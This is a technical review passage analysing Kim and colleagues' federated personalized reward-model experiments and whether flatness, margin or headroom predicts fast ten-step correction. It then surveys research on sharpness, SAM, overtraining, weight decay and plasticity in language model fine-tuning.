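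FedBiscuit's low scores are weak evidence against training separate models for different groups. Wu and colleagues designed it to produce a committee of models whose majority vote labels data for one language model, not to give each user a starting point. Kim and colleagues' version also updates the group models very slowly. When users have equal amounts of data, each returned model gets a weight of 1/40 and the old group model keeps the rest. With about 1.25 clients per group in a round, a group model moves only about 3% of the way towards the returned models, whereas FedAvg replaces the shared model completely. In the imbalanced case, the size-balancing rule also forces users into groups of ten when their true groups have 15 or 5 members.

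The group models make a fairer comparison. With equal groups and 400 rounds, they were only 0.3 points behind FedAvg after ten steps, and they reached 92% accuracy for their users without any correction. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* criticizes existing federated methods for imposing a single reward model that averages out conflicting preferences. That criticism applies to the averaged model before correction, when it is right only half the time, but not after each user has trained it for a few steps.

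### Real annotators and larger models

For real preferences, Kim and colleagues used 144,502 comparisons of Reddit summaries by 34 annotators and treated each annotator as a client. Nobody knows what preference groups these annotators form, if any. The results with Qwen2-0.5B were:

| Method | Start | 80 steps | 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training | 51.24% | 52.12% | 54.59% |
| Pooled model | 58.06% | 57.06% | 61.00% |
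| FedAvg | 60.82% | 61.53% | 63.00% |
| FedBiscuit | 59.12% | 58.53% | 57.06% |
| Soft-FL | 60.88% | 58.71% | 57.00% |
| FedGD | 60.59% | 61.71% | 64.41% |

In this experiment, eighty steps improved the averaged model by less than one percentage point, compared with more than 40 points for simulated users. The annotators probably agreed with each other more than the simulated users did, since a shared model was right about 61% of the time before any correction. If their tastes had been opposite and evenly split, it would have been right about half the time. Correcting the model for one annotator may therefore require learning many small differences in judgement rather than reversing a preference it already represents.

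FedGD's final accuracy was 1.41 percentage points higher than plain averaging's, a difference of 24 out of 1,700 test pairs. Accuracy varied widely between annotators, with a standard deviation of 6.79 points for FedGD and 9.10 for plain averaging. Much of this variation may come from testing each annotator on only 50 pairs, which would produce a standard deviation of about 6.8 points by chance even if every annotator's true accuracy were 64%. The standard errors of the two mean accuracies are about 1.2 and 1.6 points, so FedGD's lead could easily be due to chance too.

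Two larger models were more accurate from the start but also gained little from correction. After 240 steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 70.29% with FedGD and 68.53% with plain averaging, and the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reached 72.35% and 71.47%. FedGD's leads correspond to about 30 and 15 test pairs. FedGD was more accurate than plain averaging with all three models, which is mildly encouraging, but the three comparisons are not independent because the same 34 annotators supplied the data each time.

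## What flatness, margin and headroom predicted in that experiment

For the simulated users, Kim and colleagues also measured the gradient quotient, the reward margins and the headroom of each starting point before any local steps. The table lists the seven starting points by how many wrongly ranked pairs ten local steps corrected:

| Starting point | Groups | GQ | Average margin, wrong pairs | Wrong pairs with positive headroom | Wrong pairs corrected | Right pairs kept |
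|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | Equal | 0.10 | −2.34 | 96.00% | 91.99% | 94.01% |
| Averaged, groups sampled evenly | Unequal | 0.27 | −3.65 | 93.44% | 90.62% | 93.42% |
| Group models | Unequal | 0.95 | −11.79 | 58.42% | 26.14% | 97.60% |
| Group models | Equal | 0.86 | −12.39 | 59.51% | 25.77% | 97.28% |
| Pooled | Equal | 1.14 | −15.77 | 62.02% | 21.49% | 82.32% |
| Pooled | Unequal | 1.09 | −19.42 | 69.61% | 20.14% | 86.50% |
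| Averaged | Unequal | 0.72 | −27.02 | 96.74% | 2.09% | 99.11% |

Kim and colleagues explain fast correction mainly by flatness, and they attribute the flatness to small margins. They don't compare how well each measure ranks the starting points. The comparison below uses their published figures, but the calculations and conclusions are this report's.

### How well each measure ranks the starting points

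Seven starting points give 21 comparisons between two of them. A measure gets a comparison right if it favors the starting point with the higher correction rate. The last column leaves out the two starting points with small margins:

| Measure | Right out of 21 | Right out of 10, large margins only |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller margin on wrong pairs | 21 | 10 |
| Lower GQ | 15 | 4 |
| Larger share with positive headroom | 9 | 0 |

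Kendall's rank coefficient is the number of right comparisons minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one. Here it is 1.00 for margin, 0.43 for GQ and −0.14 for headroom.

The correction rate falls without exception as the average margin moves further below zero. GQ separates the two starting points that are quick to correct from the five that are slow, which accounts for ten of its 15 correct comparisons. Among the slow ones, it does slightly worse than guessing. The averaged model from unequal groups is flatter than all the pooled and group models, but it corrects the fewest pairs.

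Headroom was a poor predictor of correction on the same model. A gradient step would raise the margin of 96.74% of its wrong pairs, but ten steps corrected only 2.09% of them. Kim and colleagues conclude that the update points in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. Their tables give the share of pairs with positive headroom but not its average size, so we can't calculate how many steps the wrong pairs would have needed.

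Among the five slow starting points, the headroom share predicts the wrong order in every comparison, possibly because a model with a strong, uniform lean makes consistent mistakes. One step then moves nearly all of them in the right direction, but the same lean has put them far from the boundary.

Headroom is no better at predicting which right pairs stay right. In the averaged model from unequal groups, only 3.08% of the right pairs had positive headroom, yet 99.11% of all the right pairs stayed right because their average margin was +27.90. In the evenly sampled model, 75.78% of the right pairs had positive headroom and the average margin was +3.59, and 93.42% stayed right.

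Kim and colleagues also report the measures for FedGD, their group-discovery method, with different numbers of groups:

| Groups found | GQ | Average margin, wrong pairs | Wrong pairs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | −2.94 | 85.42% |
| 3 | 0.29 | −4.18 | 89.72% |
| 4 | 0.27 | −3.65 | 90.62% |

The run with four groups is the evenly sampled model from the first table. The run with two groups has the best margin and GQ but corrected the fewest pairs. All three runs start close to the boundary and correct most of their mistakes, so differences of this size may be due to chance in training. At most, the measures distinguish starting points that can be corrected quickly from those that are corrected slowly.

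### What else could explain the ranking

The seven starting points are not independent, because they all use the same users, prompts and base model. The two pooled models are also close to duplicates, as are the two sets of group models. If each of these pairs is counted as one case, and the two quick averaged models are too, about four distinct cases remain. Four cases would fall in perfect order by chance once in 24 times, compared with once in 5,040 for seven independent ones. The two sets of group models differ in correction rate by only 0.37 percentage points. Each set has about 160 wrong test pairs in total, so the difference is less than one pair.

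A measure can also rank models well without having any effect on the outcome. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to see which of about 40 measures predict the gap between training and test performance. The paper warns that a training setting may change both the measure and the outcome. Its example is a measure that captures only a network's depth and guesses between networks of equal depth. In the paper's data, this measure would reach a Kendall coefficient of 0.36 overall, but only 0.11 when averaged over comparisons in which a single setting varied.

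In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the training method may be a confounder, as depth can be. Averaging with balanced groups produced small margins, low GQ and a high share of positive headroom together, and it probably also changed the model's internal representations.

The wrong pairs also differ between starting points. The group models were already trained on the right preference for their users, so their wrong pairs are the roughly 8% that this training failed to fix. Some of these pairs may contain two answers that hardly differ in style. Even the quickest starting points still misranked about 7% of all test pairs after ten steps. A correction rate of 26% on the group models' wrong pairs therefore isn't comparable with 92% on pairs that are wrong only because the model has the opposite preference. Without the group models, margin still predicts all ten remaining comparisons correctly,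 while GQ predicts seven and headroom five.

The pooled models raise a different problem. With equal groups, ten steps corrected 21.49% of the pooled model's wrong pairs but spoiled 17.68% of its right ones. Much of this apparent correction may be pairs drifting across the boundary in both directions. Subtracting the share spoiled from the share corrected leaves:

- 86 and 84 points for the two quick averaged models
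- 23 to 24 points for the group models
- 4 and 7 points for the pooled models
- 1 point for the averaged model from unequal groups

By this count, margin gets 20 of the 21 comparisons right and GQ gets 16. GQ still ranks the last model too high, but that model now trails the pooled ones by 3 to 5 points instead of about 18.

The average margin also doesn't show how the individual margins are spread. Suppose ten steps raise the margin of every wrong pair by 5. If every wrong pair in the pooled model from equal groups had a margin of exactly −15.77, ten steps would correct none of them. If their distances from zero instead followed an exponential distribution with the same average, with many pairs close to zero and a few very far away, ten steps would correct 27%. The actual figure was 21%. For the averaged model from unequal groups, the same assumptions give 17%, but the actual figure was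 2%, so its wrong pairs probably cluster far from zero. The share of wrong pairs within reach of ten steps would be a better predictor than the average margin, but calculating it requires knowing how far ten steps can move a pair.

Kim and colleagues average the headroom shares over users, and they seem to do the same with the correction and retention rates. If they had calculated the rates from all test pairs together, the rates for the averaged model from unequal groups would imply an accuracy of 62.05% after ten steps, but the reported accuracy is 61.75%. That model gets about one test pair wrong for a user who prefers elementary and humorous answers, and about 45 wrong for a user with the opposite tastes. Averaging over users gives the first user's one wrong pair as much weight as the second user's 45 together.

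### The closest comparisons

With equal groups, the pooled and averaged models both started at about 50% accuracy, after the same number of updates on the same users' data. This is the cleanest comparison in the experiment because both models had about the same number of mistakes to correct. The averaged model corrected 92% of its wrong pairs and the pooled model 21%. But the averaged model was also flatter, closer to the boundary and had more headroom, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

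Models with equal accuracy can also make different mistakes. Many of the averaged model's mistakes came from its lean towards expertise and humor. In the pooled model, 62% of the wrong pairs had positive headroom, not far above the 50% expected if the training labels had no bearing on the test pairs. The pooled model may therefore have been slow to correct partly because its gradients on different pairs had little in common, which would slow correction at any margin and any curvature.

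In another comparison, the direction of the update stayed roughly constant. With unequal groups, sampling the groups evenly changed the share of wrong pairs with positive headroom only from 96.74% to 93.44%. The average margin on wrong pairs went from −27.02 to −3.65, GQ fell from 0.72 to 0.27, and the correction rate rose from 2.09% to 90.62%. The shorter distance or the steadier gradient could explain this improvement, but a better direction can't.

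The pooled and averaged models from unequal groups are the only closely matched pair for which margin and GQ give opposite predictions. Their starting accuracies were within two percentage points of each other. GQ predicts faster correction for the averaged model (0.72 against 1.09), while margin predicts it for the pooled one (−19.42 against −27.02). The pooled model corrected far more of its wrong pairs, as its margin predicts, but it also got far more of its previously right pairs wrong. Its accuracy therefore rose by only 0.65 percentage points, a net gain of 13 of the 2,000 test pairs, while the averaged model's fell by 0.05 points, a net loss of one pair. This is slight evidence that margin is a better predictor than flatness.

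After 400 rounds instead of 200, plain averaging on unequal groups did produce a model that was quick to correct. Kim and colleagues don't report that model's margins or GQ, which would be useful to know. If its wrong pairs still had an average margin of about −27, distance from the boundary could not explain the failure at 200 rounds.

### Lower and upper layers

Kim and colleagues also averaged GQ separately over the model's lower 16 layers, which are closer to the input, and its upper eight:

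| Starting point | Groups | Lower layers | Upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | Equal | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Averaged, groups sampled evenly | Unequal | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Averaged | Unequal | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Group models | Equal | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Group models | Unequal | 1.11 | 0.63 |
| Pooled | Unequal | 1.25 | 0.76 |
| Pooled | Equal | 1.29 | 0.84 |

The lower and upper halves of the layers have similar scores in the models that are quick to correct. In the other models, the lower half scores 1.5 to 2.3 times as high as the upper half. Under plain averaging, switching from equal to unequal groups multiplied the lower half's score by eight and the upper half's by about four.

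Kim and colleagues say the lower layers detect the difference in style. They base this division of roles on earlier studies of fast adaptation, which commonly separate a shared representation from task-specific upper layers, but they don't test whether it holds in this model. Lower layers might also score higher because more of their gradient components are close to zero, which inflates the quotient. A direct test would be to freeze the lower layers during the ten local steps and measure how much correction remains.

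Looking at the layers separately doesn't improve the predictions. Each half ranks the seven starting points in the same order as the full GQ, so each makes the same six mistakes.

### An experiment to separate margin from flatness

The simplest way to change margins without changing any ranking is to multiply all the rewards by a constant. Dividing the rewards of the averaged model from unequal groups by 11.5 changes the average margin on its wrong pairs to −2.35, almost the same as in the averaged model from equal groups. If a small margin were enough for fast correction, ten steps should then correct about 92% of the wrong pairs.

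They probably wouldn't, because rescaling the rewards doesn't change how many steps AdamW needs to reach the boundary. The correction rate should stay near 2%, though the right pairs would have some effect because they regain weight in the gradient when their margins shrink.

Rescaling changes the curvature as well. Multiplying the rewards by c also multiplies ∇m and ∇²m by c, so for one pair the Hessian becomes

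H = c² ℓ''(cm) ∇m∇mᵀ + c ℓ'(cm) ∇²m

As before, the first term comes from the shape of the loss function and the second from the network. For a pair with a margin of −27.02, dividing the rewards by 11.5 cuts the network's term to about 8% of its original size. The loss function's term rises from almost zero, but its largest curvature is only 0.0006G, where G is the original ‖∇m‖². If the network's term dominates, GQ falls roughly twelvefold for a user whose pairs are all confidently wrong. The rescaled model would then look flat and close to the boundary but still be slow to correct.

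Scaling up the rewards can also make the loss look flatter, because ℓ'' shrinks exponentially with the size of the margin while c² grows much more slowly. *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (Singh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2025) studied the same two terms in classifiers and language models. It points out that a network can reduce the loss function's term by becoming overconfident, whether its predictions are right or wrong, and calls this reduction spurious. In the paper's language models, SAM, a training method that seeks flat regions, pushed towards flatness mostly through this term, and the models usually ended up worse than with AdamW alone. A flatness score can therefore improve because a model has become more confident.

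A better experiment would change the starting margin and the steadiness of the gradient independently. One could keep a frozen copy of the starting model and train on

new margin = s · m₀ + c · (m − m₀)

where m₀ is the frozen model's margin on a pair and m is the margin of the model in training. At the start m equals m₀, so the new margin is s · m₀, and any positive s preserves every ranking. The constant c multiplies the effect of each parameter change. Dividing AdamW's learning rate by c cancels this for the first step, which then changes the margin by about as much as before. But the parameters move only 1/c as far, so ∇m changes by only 1/c as large a fraction.

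Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, proved that if a model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant, training follows almost the same path as for a linear model, whose gradient ∇m never changes. In their experiments, convolutional image networks performed worse when trained this way, which is a reason not to assume that a steadier gradient is always better.

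Two settings applied to the averaged model from unequal groups would test the competing explanations:

- With s = 0.087 and c = 1, the wrong pairs start at about −2.35, while ∇m and ∇²m stay as they were. If ten steps now correct most of the wrong pairs, distance from the boundary was the obstacle.
- With s = 1 and c = 7, the wrong pairs still start at −27.02, but ∇m changes about seven times less per step, which matches the ratio between the GQ values of 0.72 and 0.10. If the correction rate rises sharply, the unsteady gradient was the obstacle.

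The separation isn't perfect, because bringing a pair closer to the boundary also increases the loss function's share of the curvature. That increase works against fast correction, so success in the first setting would be more convincing. Flatness would have to be measured along the AdamW step, since the plain gradient step in GQ responds differently to c.

In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) similarly varied the size of the initial outputs independently of the constant that multiplies them, using classifiers trained from random starting values. With the learning rate adjusted for that constant, the time before the outputs changed substantially was roughly proportional to their initial size. The time before ∇m changed appreciably depended mainly on the constant. Networks with smaller initial outputs gained accuracy sooner, but the accuracy curves looked similar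 later in training.

This is the best evidence that the size of a model's initial outputs affects early learning separately from curvature. But random initial outputs aren't a learned preference for the wrong answer, so the experiment still needs to be done on trained reward models. It would take only ten local steps per user from existing models, with no further federated training. Repeating it on models from several training runs, and reporting results for each preference group, would also show how much of the original ranking was due to chance.

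## Sharpness and later fine-tuning in language models

Kim and colleagues compared seven starting points for one small reward model. Other researchers have studied flatness in a wider range of language models, but most measured how much a model forgot during later training, or how well it performed at the end, rather than how fast it learned. Many also measured the flatness of the loss on old data, which affects forgetting, rather than on the new data.

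### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning harder

A language model first learns to predict text from a large general collection, a stage called pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases where more pretraining doesn't give a better starting point for later training, although developers usually assume it does.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, saved at different stages of its pretraining. They trained each copy on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant, using the best learning rate for that copy. Before fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions, which was the new task, and 2% worse on a set of science questions,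 which tested old abilities. The researchers call this *catastrophic overtraining*.

The effect didn't appear in OLMo-7B, a larger model, when it was pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. When OLMo-1B was trained to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving the new skill, while performance on some older tasks fell.

To study the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They then added random noise to the parameters, much as the noise-based sharpness scores described earlier do. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the same amount of noise worsened its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also worsened these predictions more after longer pretraining. At high learning rates, long pretraining eventually worsened results on the new task too.

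### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

Rofin and colleagues link this growing sensitivity to the learning rate η used in pretraining. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, exceeds 2/η. In many networks, sharpness rises during training to about this limit and then stays near it. Developers usually lower η towards the end of pretraining, which raises the limit and lets sharpness grow further.

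Rofin and colleagues used their noise-based measure to track the sharpness of five language models through pretraining. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, had a learning rate that stayed constant for most of the run and fell only at the end. In both, sharpness stayed level during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Copies of SmolLM3 from this last phase also forgot much more when fine-tuned than earlier copies did.

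This suggests that overtraining depends on learning-rate decay and not just on the number of tokens, although Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation. Springer and colleagues' small models are a partial counterexample, because they all ended pretraining at a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained longer were still more sensitive. The longer runs may have become sharper because they spent more steps at a low learning rate.

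Rofin and colleagues also looked at individual fine-tuning steps, which are more relevant to correction speed. For the first 100 steps of fine-tuning OLMo-1B, they measured the loss on the new data and how far the model's internal representations rotated from their original directions at points along each step. The rotation grew in proportion to the step's length, but each further increase in length improved the loss by less.

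The descent inequality explains this. In a direction with constant curvature h, the improvement per unit of movement is proportional to 1 − ηh/2, so the movement needed per unit of improvement is proportional to

1 / (1 − ηh/2)

This is 1.1 when ηh = 0.2, 2 when ηh = 1 and 10 when ηh = 1.8. Only the product ηh matters, so doubling the curvature has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Consistent with this, the experiment found that at a fixed learning rate, later and sharper copies of OLMo-1B were more likely to overshoot the point of lowest loss along a step, and their representations rotated more.

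A model that starts at a sharp point can therefore improve less with each step, as the argument for flatness predicts. But when Rofin and colleagues varied the learning rate for a single starting point, the loss on the new data fell at similar speeds while the rotation differed greatly. Steps that were large relative to the curvature did harm mainly by causing forgetting rather than by slowing learning.

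### Sharpness-aware minimization

If sharpness makes a model forget, developers could try to reduce it before fine-tuning. *Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM) does this by replacing each ordinary training step with two:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current parameters θ, and move a short distance ρ uphill to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at this new point, return to θ, and use that gradient for the downhill step.

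For the earlier loss ½(x² + 10y²) at x = y = 1, the ordinary gradient is (1, 10). With ρ = 0.1, SAM uses a gradient of about (1.01, 11), which is 1% larger in the shallow direction and 10% larger in the steep one. SAM therefore takes a relatively larger step in the steep direction. Computing the extra gradient roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

Singh and colleagues found that SAM usually produced worse language models than AdamW. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that SAM's pretraining loss was similar to or higher than AdamW's, but that its models forgot less when fine-tuned. They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with SAM or AdamW, fine-tuned them on five datasets, and compared runs that reached the same loss on the new data. In a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion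 tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after AdamW and by 0.1 after SAM.

When Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, the SAM models still forgot less. They matched the loss to check whether SAM helped only because it trains more slowly and so avoids overtraining. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay phase also reduced forgetting, which fits Rofin and colleagues' explanation. The shortest decay tested, 5% of training, gave the best retention, although 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss.

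The curvature of the pretraining loss along the path that fine-tuning took was lower in the models trained with SAM. The distance the weights moved didn't explain the difference in forgetting. This curvature helps explain forgetting, but it can't be used to choose a starting point because the path isn't known before fine-tuning.

To reduce the cost, Watts and colleagues used SAM only in *mid-training*, a shorter phase between pretraining and fine-tuning. They took OLMo-2-1B, which had already been pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the original AdamW recipe. The two versions averaged 42.9 and 43.2 on a set of general benchmarks. Watts and colleagues then fine-tuned both to the same loss on each of four datasets and measured how far the benchmark average fell:

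| Fine-tuning dataset | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Tülu-3 (following instructions) | 35% |
| MusicPile (music) | None |

The paper reports an improvement on all four datasets in its results section, but its conclusion states that SAM didn't reduce forgetting on MusicPile, the music dataset. Storing each parameter in only four bits also did 40% less damage to the model trained with SAM, which supports the view that the model had become less sensitive to parameter changes in general. All these figures come from one mid-training run with each optimizer, and they compare retention at a given fine-tuning loss rather than the number of steps needed to reach it.

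### Sharpness in direct preference optimization

SAM can also be used during preference training. In DPO, the probability of the preferred response sometimes falls even as the gap between it and the rejected response widens. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces this "squeezing effect" to curvature.

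They analyze a simplified model that chooses among a fixed set of answers, with its internal representations frozen. The error is the difference between the model's probabilities and the labelled answer. In a direction with curvature λ, one step changes the error by about

new error ≈ (1 − ημ(λ + rλ²)) · old error

Here μ is the squared length of the representation, and r is proportional to SAM's uphill distance ρ, so r = 0 gives ordinary gradient descent. For the preferred response, η is positive and the error shrinks fastest in the steepest directions. Training on the rejected response lowers its probability, which is equivalent to making η negative. The error then grows, again fastest in the steepest directions, and probability shifts to the answer that was already most likely, which may not be the preferred one.

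Making r negative for the rejected response slows this growth, mainly in directions where curvature is high. For example, with ημ = −0.5, the error in a direction with λ = 0.4 grows by 20% per step under ordinary gradient descent and by 12% when r = −1. In a direction with λ = 0.1, the growth falls only from 5% to 4.5%.

Ordinary SAM would nearly double the computation DPO needs, so one paper applies the uphill step only to the output layer, which adds almost no computation. It reports better final results with Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B-IT. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM raised the probability of preferred responses and slowed the fall of rejected ones. These changes have opposite effects on the reward margin, so they don't show that SAM reverses a ranking in fewer steps. The squeezing effect also has no direct equivalent in a reward model.

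### Flatness after supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested whether flatness predicts the results of this training. They used datasets from four customers of their employer, Baseten, which runs AI models for businesses. Each dataset had its own evaluation of how well a model did the customer's task. They measured general ability with IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

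They estimated the Hessian trace from first derivatives. Their method samples a token from the model's own predictions, computes the gradient of its log-probability and takes the squared length. If the model fits the data well, the average over many samples equals the Hessian trace. A higher trace means a sharper loss. Their main rank correlations, where −1 or +1 would be a perfect ordering, were:

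| Models compared | Outcome | Rank correlation with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models before fine-tuning | Customer tasks | −0.90 |
| The same nine, adjusted for model size | Customer tasks | about −0.15 |
| Fine-tuning runs of different lengths | Customer tasks | +0.34 |
| Fine-tuning runs of different lengths, at fixed loss | IFEval | −0.19 |
| Eight fine-tuned models from two optimizers | IFEval | −0.71 |

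Most of the strong first correlation disappeared when O'Neill and colleagues controlled for model size, because larger models had both a lower trace per parameter and better scores.

Sharper models did better on the customer's task (the +0.34 also appears to be at fixed loss) but worse on general instructions. Training time could explain both results. The runs of different lengths made one, two, four or eight passes through the data. More passes maintained or raised the task score but often lowered the IFEval score, which fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight for Qwen3-8B on a customer-support dataset. If the trace also rose with more passes, it would correlate with both outcomes even if it caused neither. Holding the loss fixed doesn't rule this out, because the validation loss fell until about the second pass and then rose, so a short run and a long one can have the same loss.

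O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on all four datasets with each of two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole rather than each number separately. The models trained with Muon had a trace lower by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8, and they scored higher on IFEval for every dataset, by 0.09 on average. Scores on the customer tasks were about equal. Across the eight models, the trace had a rank correlation of −0.71 with IFEval score, compared with −0.36 for the loss. But there are only four pairs of models to compare, and Muon would score higher in all four by chance one time in 16. Muon may also preserve general ability for reasons unrelated to flatness.

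When only the learning rate and batch size varied, the trace did not reliably predict task scores. This comparison covered 224 runs of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Lower validation loss correlated with better task scores in all four combinations of model and method, with correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. The trace was a weaker predictor in all four, and its correlation had the wrong sign in one. Among pairs of runs with nearly equal loss, the flatter run had the higher score 57% to 77% of the time. The strongest result, 17 of 22 pairs, had a reported p-value of 0.008, but it was the best of several comparisons.

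Another run supports Rofin and colleagues' finding that high learning rates cause more forgetting. After eight passes through the same customer-support dataset, a constant learning rate gave a validation loss of 0.13 and an IFEval score of 0.15, while a decaying rate gave a loss of 0.14 and a score of 0.39.

Except in their first comparison, O'Neill and colleagues measured flatness at the end of fine-tuning. Their results therefore concern the finished model, whereas predicting correction speed requires a measurement at the start. Flatness at the start need not imply flatness at the end, or vice versa.

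### Weight decay and the ability to keep learning

*Plasticity* is a model's ability to learn new data, and *stability* is its ability to keep what it has already learned. AdamW's weight decay hardly matters over ten steps, but it can affect plasticity over a whole pretraining run.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different decay weights and fine-tuned them on a range of tasks. The usual weight is 0.1. The table compares the values that gave the lowest pretraining loss with those that gave the best average performance after fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets:

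| Model | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5B and 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last case, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model performed noticeably better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues measure plasticity by final performance, so a model can score well either because it learned more during fine-tuning or because it started out better at the task.

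The paper suggests several reasons for the improvement. A linear classifier could more easily identify a text's sentiment or topic from the representations of models pretrained with stronger weight decay. Similarly, the averaged reward model could detect humor without strongly favoring it. Strong weight decay also roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine which earlier tokens a model attends to, which may keep the model from fitting noise in the pretraining data.

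The evidence on stability is more limited. Stronger weight decay during pretraining narrowed the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data from the same source. Han and colleagues interpret this as less overfitting and more forgetting of individual training examples. This result doesn't show how much a model forgets when fine-tuned, and they leave the trade-off between stability and plasticity largely to future work.

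Weight decay can also distort flatness scores by changing the scale of the weights, much as rescaling LoRA's two matrices does. If a normalization step follows a layer, doubling the layer's weights leaves the normalized output unchanged but halves the gradient and cuts the curvature to a quarter. An AdamW step still moves each weight by about η, which is now half as large relative to the weight. The model with larger weights therefore has a flatter loss but learns more slowly. By shrinking the weights, strong weight decay could speed up learning while making the loss sharper.

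### A direct measurement of learning speed

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested how quickly models learned a new language. They trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings, on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. They measured learning speed by the area under the validation loss curve during this training, which is smaller when the loss falls sooner.

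At first, training on other languages often made Vietnamese easier to learn. Later it made it harder. The two smallest models began to get worse immediately after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters did so only after the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated that the decline begins after

T = 0.000013 · P^0.8269

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with one billion parameters, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, not far from where Springer and colleagues saw overtraining in OLMo-1B. This is an extrapolation to a model three times larger than any they tested, and Springer and colleagues measured a different outcome.

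The changes in learning speed were small. The largest model's area fell by a little more than 1.5% before rising again. The area also depends on how well a model predicts Vietnamese before the first step, so it doesn't measure speed alone.

None of the study's measurements inside the networks consistently tracked the loss of plasticity. Average parameter size often grew, but in the model with 106 million parameters it fell for 12 cycles while learning slowed. In the model with 53 million parameters, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive, but the model with 12 million lost more plasticity without a comparable rise in inactive units. Attention heads that focused on very few tokens, or spread their attention almost evenly, also followed different patterns in different models. The study didn't report sharpness, so it doesn't show whether flatter models learned faster.

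Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up at the start of each block, so the late learning-rate decay that coincided with sharpening and forgetting in SmolLM3 can't explain their models' slower learning. This suggests that slow learning and forgetting can have different causes.

### Predicting a run from its first 100 steps

Flatness may be more useful when combined with other measurements, as in *TuneAhead*, the predictor from Luo and colleagues described earlier. Fourteen of its 24 features, such as size and the number of near-duplicates, describe the dataset. The other ten, including flatness, come from the 100-step trial run. A set of decision trees then predicts the final score.

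The predictor was tested on 370 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct runs that were not used to train it. It predicted accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a root-mean-square error of 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of its predictions were within 3 points of the true score. In an example with four promising runs and six poor ones, stopping the poor runs early reduced total compute by 37.4%.

This accuracy comes from all the features together, not from flatness alone. Another feature, how fast the loss falls during the trial, measures learning speed, but Luo and colleagues use it to predict the final result. The approach also makes little sense for a correction that takes only ten steps, because a 100-step trial is ten times as long. Making the correction and testing the outcome would take less compute.

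### What this implies for ten-step correction

These studies give better evidence that flatness reduces forgetting than that it speeds up learning. But less forgetting could make correction faster by allowing larger steps. Forgetting is roughly proportional to the curvature of the old loss multiplied by the square of the distance moved. If SAM reduced that curvature to a fifth, the parameters could move √5 (about 2.2) times as far with the same amount of forgetting. A developer could then use a learning rate 2.2 times as high. If the margin's gradient stayed steady, the same number of steps could correct pairs that start 2.2 times as far from the decision boundary.

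Kim and colleagues' comparison would not show this benefit because it used the same learning rate for every starting point. That rate, 0.00001, may also have been unusually low. O'Neill and colleagues tested LoRA on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that a learning rate of 0.001 was close to the best at every size. Runs became unstable only at 0.003. Kim and colleagues' rate was a hundred times lower than 0.001 and below the lowest rate that O'Neill and colleagues tried.

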